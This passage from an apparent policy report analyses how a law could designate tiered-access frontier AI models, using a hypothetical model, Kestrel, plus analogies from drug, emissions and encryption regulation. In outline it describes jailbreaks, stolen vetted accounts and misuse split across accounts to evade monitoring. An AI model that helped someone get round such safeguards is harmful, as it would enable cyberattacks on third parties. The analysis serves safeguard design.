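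The usual complaint about the high-water mark is that one high rating makes everything else expensive. Suppose an agency has secret archives that nobody needs in a hurry. The archives rate high for confidentiality and low for availability, but the confidentiality rating makes the overall level high, so the agency starts with costly requirements for backup sites and rapid recovery.

The federal government has partly accepted this complaint. CNSS, the committee that sets security rules for military and intelligence systems, rejects the single overall level in *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022). It keeps the three ratings separate so that agencies can choose controls more precisely and make fewer adjustments later. CNSS still sets strict requirements, since it assumes that disloyal insiders exist and that advanced attackers may already be inside the networks.

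NIST kept the single level but allows corrections. Its *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* lists more than fifty controls that serve only one of the three goals, usually availability. An agency may downgrade such a control if the system's original rating for that goal was lower than its overall level, a risk assessment supports the change, and the change doesn't weaken the protection of information that matters for security. An agency can also split a level, for example into low-moderate and high-moderate, according to myctrl.tools' *RA-2(1) Impact-Level Prioritization*, which reproduces the NIST control.

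Both corrections separate kinds of harm. Under both, an agency must still account for its most sensitive information, even if most of its files are harmless. The AI equivalent would be the separate thresholds for cyber and biological danger described earlier. The federal example therefore supports criticizing a single score for all dangers, but it gives little support to a public-tier rule.

An agency that wants a lower rating can often move its sensitive files to a separate system, but Kestrel's developer can't do the same with the expert version if it runs on the same weights as the public one. The developer's easiest way to avoid a high rating may be to stop offering the expert version.

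### The case for the public tier

Some writers who support restricted access come near this position without proposing it as a rule for designation. RUSI thinks there are reasonable arguments for tiers, including giving vetted experts versions with and without guardrails. The software developer Simon Willison supported Anthropic's decision to limit Mythos Preview to security researchers, as the title of his post makes clear: Willison (2026), *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. A reconstructed argument for designating by the public version also has four premises:

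- Nearly everyone who uses a model uses only the public version.
- Full duties on that version can add cost without adding safety.
- A stricter rule would discourage access for defenders and researchers, or push it out of sight.
- Added conditions can deal with the dangers of the vetted tiers.

The claim about users is clearly true for models like Fable, which was available to hundreds of millions of people in June, when only a few organisations had access to Mythos 5. Its implications are less clear, because the victims of a cyberattack need not have used the model. The number of users therefore indicates how many people the duties would affect, but not how many the model puts at risk.

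Whether full duties on the public version are wasteful depends on the duty. Protecting the weights adds no expense, because the expert version needs the same protection. Outside tests of the public filters would probably improve safety, since they could find jailbreaks before criminals do. A waiting period is harder to justify. Suppose every new version of a designated model needs a 30-day review, and Kestrel's developer wants to stop a biology filter from blocking doctors. The doctors would wait a month for a change that may carry little risk. If the rule also covers a new filter that fixes a jailbreak, the public would be less safe during the wait.

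Supporters of broad designation can answer that this is a reason to design the duties better. They can also note that developers still sell their public versions in Europe and California, where duties already cover the whole model. That is some evidence that large companies can bear the cost, but weaker evidence that small ones can.

The claim that conditions can manage the risks of the vetted tiers is the easiest to overstate. Identity checks and usage logs can reduce misuse by customers, but they do nothing to prevent theft of the weights, and they can't make up for a regulator that lacks the power to enforce them. If a public-tier rule leaves Kestrel undesignated, someone still has to require its developer to protect the weights.

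### Would a strict rule close trusted access?

Designation can give a developer an incentive to close its expert tier. Suppose designation costs Kestrel's developer $50 million a year across all versions, while the expert tier earns $20 million. If the expert tier is the only reason for the designation, closing it leaves the developer $30 million a year better off. The forty organisations might have been using the tier to prevent $200 million of damage, but the developer doesn't receive that money.

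Nobody knows yet how often developers would make this choice. Anthropic and OpenAI opened their permissive tiers while the EU's duties for powerful models were already in force, but those duties continue if a developer closes a vetted tier, so they give developers no incentive to close one. Developers also have reasons to keep such tiers open even at a loss. RUSI notes that a close relationship with the US government can help a company win contracts, and a developer might not want to withdraw a tool that government agencies and banks rely on.

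A developer could also keep the expert version but disguise it as an in-house service or a test version. A regulator may learn more from a developer that openly lists its vetted customers than from one that has reason to hide them.

Developers have less incentive to close the expert tier if the designation depends on the underlying model rather than the least restricted tier, because closing it would not change the designation. People who mainly fear losing trusted access therefore have a reason to dislike the least-restricted-tier rule, but not necessarily to prefer the public-tier rule.

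### What defenders gain from permissive versions

How much it would matter to lose vetted access depends on what that access achieves. When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, it reported that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of zero-days in critical infrastructure. Willison saw the restricted release as a way to give the software industry time to prepare.

These finds are good evidence of what the model can do, but weaker evidence of what the programme adds. Anthropic gave the figure at launch, so its own researchers had presumably done much of the work before most partners started. The figure also counts every flaw the model found, whether or not anyone has fixed it. A discovery protects users only once the software's maker has written a patch and customers have installed it. Software makers were issuing fixes at record rates by September, as one would expect if defenders were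 benefiting, although publicly available models can find flaws too.

The same figure also supports the opposite side. A model that can find thousands of flaws for defenders could find them for an attacker who got hold of an approved account. Because the benefit and the danger come from the same ability, evidence that trusted access is valuable is often also evidence that its failure would be serious.

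There is less evidence on how much refusals hinder defenders. The default GPT-5.5 would not write the exploit that a defender might need to check a patch, and Fable's filters have interrupted ordinary coding work. When a weaker model takes over, an engineer may lose only five minutes, or may miss a serious flaw that the weaker model could not find. Developers could measure the effect of refusals by giving some approved applicants access a few weeks before others and comparing how many flaws each group fixed.

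### What if there is no public tier?

Mythos Preview is the strongest counterexample to the public-tier rule. It had no public version to assess from April until 9 June 2026, because Anthropic at first considered models of this class too dangerous for general release, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026). Under the rule, that same concern would have kept the model from being designated.

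A law could fill the gap by treating the most widely available version as the public one. That works until the developer opens a real public tier. Suppose Kestrel starts with only its expert version, which completes 80 tasks. The threshold is 50, so the regulator designates the model. Three months later the developer adds a public version that completes 3 tasks. The designation now depends on that version and lapses, even though the expert version is unchanged and millions more people can use the model.

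| | Only the expert version on offer | Public version added |
|---|---|---|
| Score that the law looks at | 80 | 3 |
| Result under the patched public-tier rule | Designated | Not designated |
| Result under the least-restricted-tier rule | Designated | Designated |

Supporters of the rule could accept this result because added conditions would cover the expert tier once the designation ended. But it is hard to explain why forty organisations should trigger full duties in March and lighter ones in June when their access has not changed.

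Making the designation permanent would avoid the reversal but treat equally capable models differently. If a rival model, Merlin, had the same abilities and the same two versions as Kestrel, but its developer released both versions on the same day, Merlin would never be designated. Kestrel would be designated permanently only because its developer had been more cautious and given experts access first.

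The problem may return soon. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* tied the pause to better filters against misuse. He also announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in pretraining, the first large training run, for the company's next model. Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that this delay does not affect the models already on sale.

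A pause on general release does not rule out a release to vetted customers. If Anthropic did that, its newest model would again have a restricted tier and no public one. If it kept the model in-house, the least-restricted-tier rule would also have no tier to apply to, unless the law counted staff-only versions. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently did not see the pause as a disaster. Models without a public tier could therefore become more common.

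### Who chooses the trusted users?

Both rules affect how many people get a permissive version, so it matters who chooses those people. RUSI asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what recourse people have if they are denied access. At first the developers chose who got access. In July, The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* relayed a CNBC report, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the government would have to approve the partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak. The approvals were to go through Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. A White House official denied that the government approves AI releases and called participation voluntary.

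Anthropic's later rules are consistent with part of the CNBC report, since the company and the US government jointly review new applicants for its most permissive cyber tier. This does not show that officials approve every customer in every programme.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the government has not published its own list of trusted partners for early access to new models either, and that only a handful of companies attended the August briefing on the federal framework. Smaller companies and those that release open models feared that customers would move to closed models that seemed to have government approval. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, who wants more regulation than Thierer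 does, also objected to the secrecy and argued that oversight belongs in a civilian agency.

Some secrecy is defensible, because a published list of approved companies would show criminals whose accounts to steal, and very detailed criteria would help them write convincing applications. But a programme can publish its general criteria and offer appeals without naming its users. Banks do something similar when they check new customers for money laundering.

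Foreign users are the largest group at risk of exclusion. RUSI argues that the June export-control directive showed US allies that they could lose access to a frontier model overnight. It expects such episodes to strengthen European and British efforts to build their own models, and to push developing countries towards open-weight models, many of them Chinese. Open-weight models have no access tiers, so a policy that limits permissive versions to a few trusted American users could lead other countries to adopt models that nobody can monitor or withdraw.

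Price can also be a barrier for small organisations. Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, where a token is a short piece of text. A code review that used 10 million input tokens and 1 million output tokens would cost $375. A bank could easily afford that, but a volunteer who maintains a free software library might not be able to pay it every week. Anthropic partly addressed this with usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. Small hospitals and schools may also lack staff who could use a permissive model safely, so they may gain more from patches that others produce than from their own access.

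Access can distort competition as well. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, were among the first Glasswing partners. A rival outside the programme would have had to compete without the model. Anthropic had good reasons to start with companies that protect many customers, but doing so also favours firms that are already large.

Each rule's effect on fairness is hard to predict. A public-tier rule could reward a developer for restricting access to dangerous functions, which would make whoever controls that access more important. A least-restricted-tier rule might lead a developer to close its expert tier, leaving nobody outside the company with the permissive version. But if the developer keeps that tier, the rule could also encourage wider access than is safe, because the model already has the designation. Kestrel's legal class, for example, would be the same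 whether the tier admitted forty organisations or 4,000.

Toh and Jain would take much of this decision away from developers and politicians. They recommend that an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, certify each system's access class against published evidence, and that an international standards body publish the criteria. RUSI favours shared standards partly because they would help developers, who now negotiate their terms alone, resist government pressure. Independent certifiers could still favour their own country's firms, and they would need enough staff to keep up with models that change every few months.

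### Which premises are facts and which are values?

Better evidence could settle some of the disagreement, but not all of it.

| Premise | Kind | What would help to decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting and filters fail often enough to matter | Factual | Rates of stolen accounts, misuse by approved users and successful jailbreaks |
| Developers would hide dangerous functions behind easy applications | Factual prediction | Admission rates before and after a public-tier law |
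| Full duties on the public version add cost without safety | Factual, but different for each duty | What each duty costs and which incidents it prevents |
| A strict rule would close or conceal trusted access | Factual prediction | Whether developers withdraw tiers, and why |
| Danger to which only a few people have access should count against the whole model | Mainly a value judgement | Agreement on what a designation is for |
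| Missing a dangerous model is worse than designating a safe one | Value judgement about how to weigh estimated harms | Agreement on how many needless designations are worth one prevented disaster |
| Some people may have abilities that others are denied | Value judgement | Agreement on fair criteria and appeals |

The factual questions are hard to answer partly because developers hold most of the data. They know how many vetted accounts they have closed and why. A regulator could require them to report these figures and reasons before choosing between the two rules.

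Regulators with complete data could still disagree. Suppose two regulators agree that Kestrel has a 5% chance of needing the duties of a designated model. One thinks a missed model is ten times as bad as a needless designation, so her threshold for designation is about 9% and she does not designate Kestrel. The other thinks it is a hundred times as bad, so his threshold is about 1% and he designates it.

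## How can one model carry different conditions on different tiers?

A law can give a model one designation and still attach different duties to each version. US drug, air-pollution and export rules do something similar for products that are more dangerous in some forms or settings than in others. Developers have already written conditions for trusted access, and a regulator could adopt many of them.

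### One drug in two schedules

US law sorts drugs with a potential for abuse into five schedules. The strictest, Schedule I, is for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. The Drug Enforcement Administration's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2000) put GHB, a depressant that people take for euphoria, into Schedule I after the agency documented 65 deaths related to it. The same rule put any GHB medicine that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later approved into the less strict Schedule III. The FDA approved one such medicine, Xyrem, in July 2002 to treat sudden attacks of muscle weakness in people with narcolepsy.

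The active ingredient, GHB, is the same in both schedules. The health department recommended the split largely because of how people got the drug. It knew of no abuse involving GHB from an authorised study, and it thought abusers were unlikely to get GHB from studies because they could easily make it from common ingredients.

The lighter schedule came with extra conditions. According to the Federal Register (2005), doctors must write the medical need on each prescription, and pharmacies must verify that the doctor has the right registration. Manufacturers and distributors must report their transactions. The FDA's approval limited Xyrem's distribution to a single central pharmacy. Anyone who distributes the medicine illegally still faces the Schedule I penalties.

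Congress also varied a single duty without changing a drug's schedule. GHB for authorised trials stayed in Schedule I, but manufacturers and distributors could store it under Schedule III security rules. This is close to a tier condition, since only one group of handlers had a different duty.

Marijuana is a more recent example. As of July 2026, the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, listed marijuana in Schedule III if it was in an FDA-approved product or covered by a state medical marijuana licence. The same plant can therefore be in different schedules depending on the supplier's legal status.

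A vetted AI tier resembles the medicine because it gives selected people a dangerous product through a controlled channel. The precedent suggests that such a tier could have lighter duties than the unguarded model, as long as the developer tracks who uses it. But the health department's reasoning depended partly on GHB being easy to make. Nobody can make a frontier model at home, so until an open-weight model catches up, stolen access to a vetted tier may be worth much more to a criminal than a stolen bottle of Xyrem. A thief can also use one account for many attacks, although the developer can close the account, whereas a pharmacy can't take back a swallowed dose.

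### Air pollution: only enforceable limits count

US air-pollution law classifies factories and power plants partly by their "potential to emit", the most pollution they could release under their physical and operational design. The Code of Federal Regulations (2006) counts filters and limits on operating hours as part of that design only if the federal government can enforce them. A September 2026 copy from the compliance publisher J. J. Keller has the same wording.

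Suppose a boiler could emit 180 tons a year if it ran day and night, and the threshold for a stricter class is 100 tons. An enforceable permit that limits the boiler to half those hours cuts its potential emissions to 90 tons and keeps it out of the stricter class. The regulator still counts 180 tons if the owner promises to run it half the time but has no such permit.

States can define the term slightly differently. The Illinois General Assembly's *Section 204.560 Potential to Emit* also accepts limits that a state or local agency can enforce both legally and in practice. A limit on operating hours that no inspector could check would presumably not be enforceable in practice.

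The same idea would let an AI regulator give developers credit for safeguards, which the EU does not do when it classifies models. Kestrel, the hypothetical model from earlier, completes 90 of 100 attack tasks without safeguards, 80 in its expert version, 30 in its defender version and 3 in its public version. If a licence made each version's safeguards legally binding, the regulator would count 80, the highest score among the versions customers were allowed to use. It would count 30 if the developer closed the expert version and the licence barred the developer from reopening it without approval. If the developer closed the expert version but kept the right to reopen it, the regulator would still count 80, so a developer couldn't avoid designation by closing that version just before the test.

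Unlike a smoke filter, an AI model's safeguards face criminals who deliberately look for jailbreaks. An AI regulator should therefore give credit only for the protection that remains after skilled testers have attacked the safeguards.

Drug law has a similarly strict test for some laboratory chemicals. Under federal regulations in the eCFR, a manufacturer can get an exemption for a preparation that contains a narcotic if added ingredients prevent abuse and the narcotic can't practically be removed. AI safeguards would rarely pass this test, because anyone who stole the weights could cheaply train away the refusals.

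### Encryption that is locked until activated

US export rules treat some encryption products differently depending on whether the encryption is ready to use. Entry 5A002 of the Commerce Department's control list covers equipment whose strong encryption is usable, is already active, or can be activated without a secure mechanism from the manufacturer. The mechanism must work for only one device or customer, as a licence key tied to one serial number does. A device whose encryption is locked this way can stay outside the entry. The key that unlocks it is a controlled item, so an exporter can't avoid the rules by sending a locked device first and the key later.

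The public version of an AI model is like the locked device, and the permission that lifts safeguards for an approved account is like the key. A regulator could therefore put most of its conditions on that permission, requiring the developer to tie it to one customer, record when it was issued and prevent the customer from passing it on.

But under the encryption test, a product counts as locked only if nobody can activate it by other means. A working jailbreak is another means, and developers don't expect to prevent every jailbreak. If a regulator applied the test literally, probably no public version of a dangerous model would count as locked. The regulator would need a weaker standard, such as one based on how much dangerous help a skilled attacker can get in a month. AI developers do have one advantage over device manufacturers, because a closed model stays on servers where the developer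 can repair a lock for everyone at once, while a device has already been shipped to the buyer.

### Checking who users are and why they need access

Identity checks are the most basic tier condition. They discourage some hostile applicants and make it easier to trace misuse to a person or company. For its cyber programme, Anthropic requires individuals to show a physical government photo ID and may ask for a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. OpenAI may ask Daybreak applicants about their security skills and the work they plan to do. A commercial contract does not guarantee approval.

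Anthropic also requires proof of purpose for its more permissive tiers, because a real name does not prove that someone has a good reason to write exploits. A penetration testing firm that applies for Red Team Access needs one recognised credential, such as a testing accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a software flaw. A smaller firm without one can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, has at least two certified testers, and can show recent client work. Anthropic prefers evidence that it can check independently, and usually does not accept a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot.

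In-house teams must confirm that someone with authority over the target system approves each test in advance. Organisations that want Specialized Access must also list the work they can't do with Red Team Access. This requirement helps keep the least restricted tier small, because applicants must show both that they are honest and that they need the extra permission.

These checks could exclude a talented newcomer who has no certificates or past clients. Staff also need time to examine the evidence, and by early December Anthropic's Red Team reviews were taking longer than the two-week target because of high demand. A law that required similar checks could set a deadline for decisions, but reviewers in a hurry might approve more bad applications.

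### Securing accounts and preventing resale

Vetting does little good if a criminal can steal the approved account. Anthropic's required security controls become stricter as the model becomes more permissive.

| Control | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in with a second factor | Any kind until 15 December 2026, then one that resists phishing | Must resist phishing | Must resist phishing |
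| Company email domain and company-controlled devices | Not required | Required | Required |
| Limits on outgoing network traffic | Not required | Required | Required |
| Background checks on staff | Not required | Required | Required |
| Single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection | Not required | Not required | Required |

At least every seven days, Defense Access customers must also replace the keys that let their software use the model. From 15 December, they must stop using long-lived keys. Under these rules, a stolen key soon becomes useless, even if the owner never notices the theft.

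Much of this relies on organisations' own attestations that they have the controls in place. In May, OpenAI likewise let organisations attest that they had phishing-resistant sign-in instead of using OpenAI's account protection. Its current terms are stricter for GPT-6 Cyber, the specialist model, because OpenAI verifies an organisation's security setup before giving it access. A regulator could reasonably accept attestations for a defender tier and require verification for an expert tier.

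Bans on resale prevent one approved customer from giving access to hundreds of unknown ones. OpenAI also bars customers from passing other people's requests through a Daybreak account or building Daybreak into a product for their own customers. Companies that want to serve outside customers can apply to a separate partner programme. Anthropic may remove a customer that offers an unapproved service. For an approved service, it requires a security contact and a named company officer who signs off on the arrangement, so that a particular person is accountable.

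### Keeping logs and watching for misuse

Logs and monitoring help a developer catch hostile users who pass the first checks. An attacker can split a task into innocent-looking requests and spread them across several accounts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that a system can't catch this if it examines each request separately and then deletes it.

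Anthropic's answer is the 30-day retention rule it introduced with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. It said then that it would not use the retained data to train new models and would log every time a person looked at it. Under the current version of the rule, in Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days and then deletes them, unless it is investigating a safety problem or has a legal duty to keep them.

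CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models because the retention rule conflicted with privacy rules, and that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use. The title overstates the change, because retention is still the default. Eligible businesses can temporarily use the Fable models for internal work without Anthropic keeping their data.

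Anthropic plans to replace that exception with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers will be able to store the logs in their own cloud accounts, where Anthropic's automated systems look for signs of serious misuse. The systems send any warnings to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to read the data. This should work well when a bank has a dishonest employee or a stolen account. It is weaker when the organisation is hostile, or when a thief controls the account that receives the warnings. A law could let customers store the logs but require that the most serious warnings also go to the developer or an independent reviewer.

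More permissive tiers do not always have stricter logging. Anthropic requires data retention in its cyber programme, but an organisation with an exemption for Fable or Mythos can use the programme's models without retention for internal work. A bank with such an exemption could therefore have fewer stored records for a permissive version of Mythos than an ordinary Fable subscriber has for the public model. A regulator might accept this for a well-supervised bank, but a tier condition should state the exception and specify what replaces the missing records.

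OpenAI treats Daybreak approval and zero data retention as separate permissions. An organisation that uses GPT-6 Cyber, the most permissive model, without data retention must set up Private Safety Processing as a substitute for ordinary logs. This system is meant to detect misuse across many requests without OpenAI staff reading them.

### Incident reports, user caps and revocation

An incident report helps people other than the first victim. If a vetted customer reports a stolen account, the developer can close it and check whether the same thief has taken others. Anthropic promised in June to send the US government its reports on misuse before publishing them. It also said it was creating a team to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock, and that it would start deploying defences immediately after confirming a jailbreak of the most severe kind.

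The deadline for a report should depend on how quickly someone could do harm. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. That may be soon enough for studying what went wrong, but it is much too late for stopping an attack in progress, because a model can finish one in less than a day.

User caps limit the number of people who could misuse a tier or have their accounts stolen. They also make vetting and monitoring easier. Anthropic strictly enforces its limits of 75 and 25 users for organisations that reach Claude through its developer console. Every administrator counts as a user, and an organisation that exceeds its limit loses the special access in all its workspaces until it is back under the cap. Organisations in these two tiers can add only members of the team named in their application.

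Revoking access limits how long misuse can continue. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. This lets it act quickly, but a hospital's security team could lose a tool it depends on because of a false alarm. A legal condition could let the developer suspend access immediately, then require it to explain the suspension and hear any appeal within a few days.

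### How company safety policies treat trusted users

Companies considered this problem before they had large trusted access programmes. The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed the company to reduce a model's safeguards for trusted users if it set criteria for doing so and showed that other controls provided equivalent assurance. Its examples of such controls included user vetting, secure access, monitoring, stored logs and incident response plans. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 listed trust-based access as one possible basis for arguing that a model's safeguards were sufficient, alongside resistance to misuse and monitoring of users.

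A legal standard of "equivalent assurance" could mean matching either the public tier's rate of successful misuse per user or its total. In the invented example of expected misuse, 100 million public users produced ten successful attempts, or one for every 10 million users. Vetted users always got the help they asked for, so to match that rate, at most 1 in 10 million of them could be hostile. No vetting programme could demonstrate that with only 20,000 users. To match the total of ten, the hostile share could be as high as 1 in 2,000. A law would have to specify which comparison it meant, and matching the total seems much more practical.

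Those versions of the company policies are now mainly of historical interest. Anthropic currently designates a model as a "Covered Model" when its capabilities call for extra safeguards, and publishes a list of these models. It added Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on the same day in November, although one is open to the public and the other only to approved partners. Anthropic applies its policies for covered models wherever customers use them, including on other companies' cloud platforms.

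The arrangement shows that a model-wide designation can coexist with different access terms. Fable and Mythos have the same default retention rule, but only Mythos requires approval. The designation also depends on capability, so the filters on Fable did not keep it off the list.

OpenAI attaches more of its conditions to particular programmes and models. Two versions of a model can have the same risk rating while the more permissive one has extra identity and security requirements. Both companies treat vetting as only a partial substitute for refusals, since they keep some safeguards on in every tier.

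### A worked design for one model

The example below shows how a regulator could combine these conditions for Kestrel, using invented numerical limits. The public version has 100 million users, the defender version has 5,000, and the expert version has 40 organisations with 25 users each.

The developer first gives the regulator a list of every version, including test and in-house copies, along with each version's safeguards and users. Independent testers then measure what the model can do without safeguards and what each version for outsiders does with its own safeguards on. They also try to jailbreak the public version. The file for Kestrel contains the scores of 90, 80, 30 and 3, as well as the score of 10 that skilled jailbreakers got from the public version.

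The regulator issues a single designation for Kestrel, and an annex lists the conditions for each tier. This arrangement works with any rule that designates the model as a whole, but a public-tier rule might need a separate law to protect the weights.

Some duties apply to every version because the danger comes from the underlying model they share. The developer must protect the weights against theft wherever it stores them, including in test laboratories, and repeat the capability tests after significant further training. It must also record which version answered each request, so that investigators can tell whether an attacker used the public model or a vetted account.

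The other duties depend on the version.

| Condition | Public version | Defender version | Expert version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Ordinary account | Photo ID or business registration | Business registration and a named team |
| Purpose | None | Description of security work | Written permission for each target, and a list of work the defender version can't do |
| Account security | User's choice | Sign-in that resists phishing | The same, on company devices and approved networks |
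| Resale | Allowed in ordinary products | Separate approval for each service | Banned |
| Logs | 30 days | 90 days | One year |
| Staff review of serious warnings | Within a day | Within four hours | Within one hour |
| Users before a new review | No limit | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Report of a serious incident | Within 15 days | Within three days | Within one day |

The time limits for reviewing warnings are based on the speed of recent attacks. The fastest run on AISI's test network took about five hours, so a reviewer who responded within one hour could stop an attack like that before it finished. Logs for vetted users are kept longer because companies may discover a break-in only months later, when thirty days of records would be of little use. However, longer storage also gives thieves more private data to steal.

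A developer could earn lighter conditions. Toh and Jain propose that a system with good evidence of safety should get the broadest access that its class permits. For example, if independent inspectors found no stolen accounts in Kestrel's defender tier for two years, the regulator might raise the limit on users. If testers showed that users could remove the safeguards, the regulator would lower the limit or require stronger vetting.

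### Events that reopen the decision

A designation can become outdated while the model's name stays the same. Drug regulations in the eCFR are very strict about changes, requiring a new application whenever the composition or trade name of an exempt chemical preparation changes. The Drug Enforcement Administration can also revoke or modify an exemption at any time.

If regulators required a new review for every change to an AI filter, developers might wait weeks to fix a jailbreak. Kestrel's regulator instead decides in advance which events are important enough to require one.

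| Event | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| New tier | Any new version for outside users | Set conditions before it opens |
| Looser safeguards | A version completes 10 more tasks than at its last full review | Review that version before release |
| More users | Defender tier passes 10,000, or expert tier passes 1,000 | Check vetting and monitoring before admitting more |
| Failed public safeguard | A jailbreak lets public users complete 30 tasks | Limit the affected subject until a fix passes tests |
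| Misused or stolen accounts | Five confirmed cases in a vetted tier within a year | Review that tier, and pause new approvals if necessary |
| Further training | The model without safeguards completes 5 more tasks | Repeat the designation test |
| Stolen weights | Any confirmed theft | Review all duties and warn likely targets |
| Equally capable open model | Anyone can download a model that completes 90 tasks | Consider lighter conditions |

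The trigger for a failed public safeguard is 30 tasks because the defender version completes 30. At that point, anyone with the jailbreak can skip the ID check and still get the capability that defenders must pass one to use.

The limit on the number of defender users matters because a large tier with moderate safeguards can produce more misuse than a small tier with almost no safeguards, as the earlier sum of expected misuse showed.

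If an equally capable open-weight model is released, the regulator should ease the rules, because the paperwork required of defenders would then prevent very little harm. The regulator should first check that the open model performs as well on long attacks.

Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak in July that lets the public version complete 35 tasks. The developer reports it and, within hours, sends all public cybersecurity requests to an older model. People can still use Kestrel to write essays or analyse spreadsheets. The regulator checks whether the same method unlocks anything new in the defender version. If it doesn't, both vetted tiers stay open while the developer trains a better filter. The public gets Kestrel's cybersecurity help back once the filter passes an outside test.

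The June 2026 shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was much more disruptive. Nationality records for vetted users might have let Anthropic keep Mythos running for Americans. Separate conditions could have let the government restrict cyber requests on Fable without blocking its other uses. But officials who feared that foreigners could get past Fable's safeguards might still have preferred to shut down both models.

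### Is this too complicated?

The table of duties for Kestrel covers eight conditions for each of three versions, which makes 24 entries. Adding two biology versions would bring the total to 40. Each entry can lead to arguments about definitions and exceptions, which a start-up with ten employees would find harder to manage than OpenAI would.

Developers' own programmes are already about this complicated. Anthropic has different limits and evidence requirements for each of its three cyber tiers, and special arrangements for several cloud platforms. Its Team plans can't separate approved users from their colleagues, so approval applies to everyone in the organisation. A law that required separate access for each employee would force Anthropic to redesign its Team plans or exclude the customers who use them.

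Regulators could reduce the work by publishing a few standard packages of conditions, such as one for defenders and another for expert attackers. A small company could then choose a package without negotiating every term. It could also avoid the conditions for vetted access by offering only a public version, though this might leave only the largest developers offering vetted access.

### Could people game it?

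A developer could loosen Kestrel's public filters in three steps, so that the public version completed 12 tasks after the first step, 21 after the second and 30 after the third. No single step would reach the trigger of 10 additional tasks. The design therefore compares each new version with the last one that had a full review, so the second step would require a new review.

The developer might also split the defender tier into two nearly identical tiers with 9,900 users each. A regulator could count versions with similar safeguards and scores as one. Customers could also try to get around user limits by applying through several subsidiaries, so an organisation's limit should cover its whole corporate group.

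Other loopholes are harder to close. A company can obtain a real certificate and then let an unqualified employee use its account, or overstate its security controls in an attestation. Random checks and penalties would discourage this but not eliminate it. Polluters can also falsify their records, but regulators still find it useful to give credit only for limits they can enforce.

### Could a regulator inspect it?

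A developer can change a filter in minutes, and a regulator can't see the change by looking at a server. The developer could therefore easily prepare for an announced inspection. A better method is to give inspectors ordinary-looking accounts in every tier and have them run a secret set of tasks at random times. If Kestrel's defender version completed 45 tasks when its file recorded 30, the regulator would know that something had changed. Inspectors would need targets they owned and permission to test them, because the tasks could do damage.

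All requests to a closed model pass through the developer's servers or those of a few cloud companies, much as all Xyrem once passed through one pharmacy. Regulators could therefore collect standard figures from these companies, such as the number of users in each tier and the number of revoked accounts, without reading ordinary conversations.

Storing logs with the customer weakens this advantage. If 500 companies keep logs in their own cloud accounts, an inspector may need permission from each one. The law could allow companies to store logs this way only if they give inspectors access, with protection for legal and medical secrets. Inspectors would still need security clearance to examine logs on classified networks.

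The regulator would also need staff to do this work. A condition requiring the developer to respond to serious warnings within an hour does little if nobody checks how long the developer takes. A regulator with only ten inspectors would do better to enforce four conditions well than to write eight and leave half unchecked.
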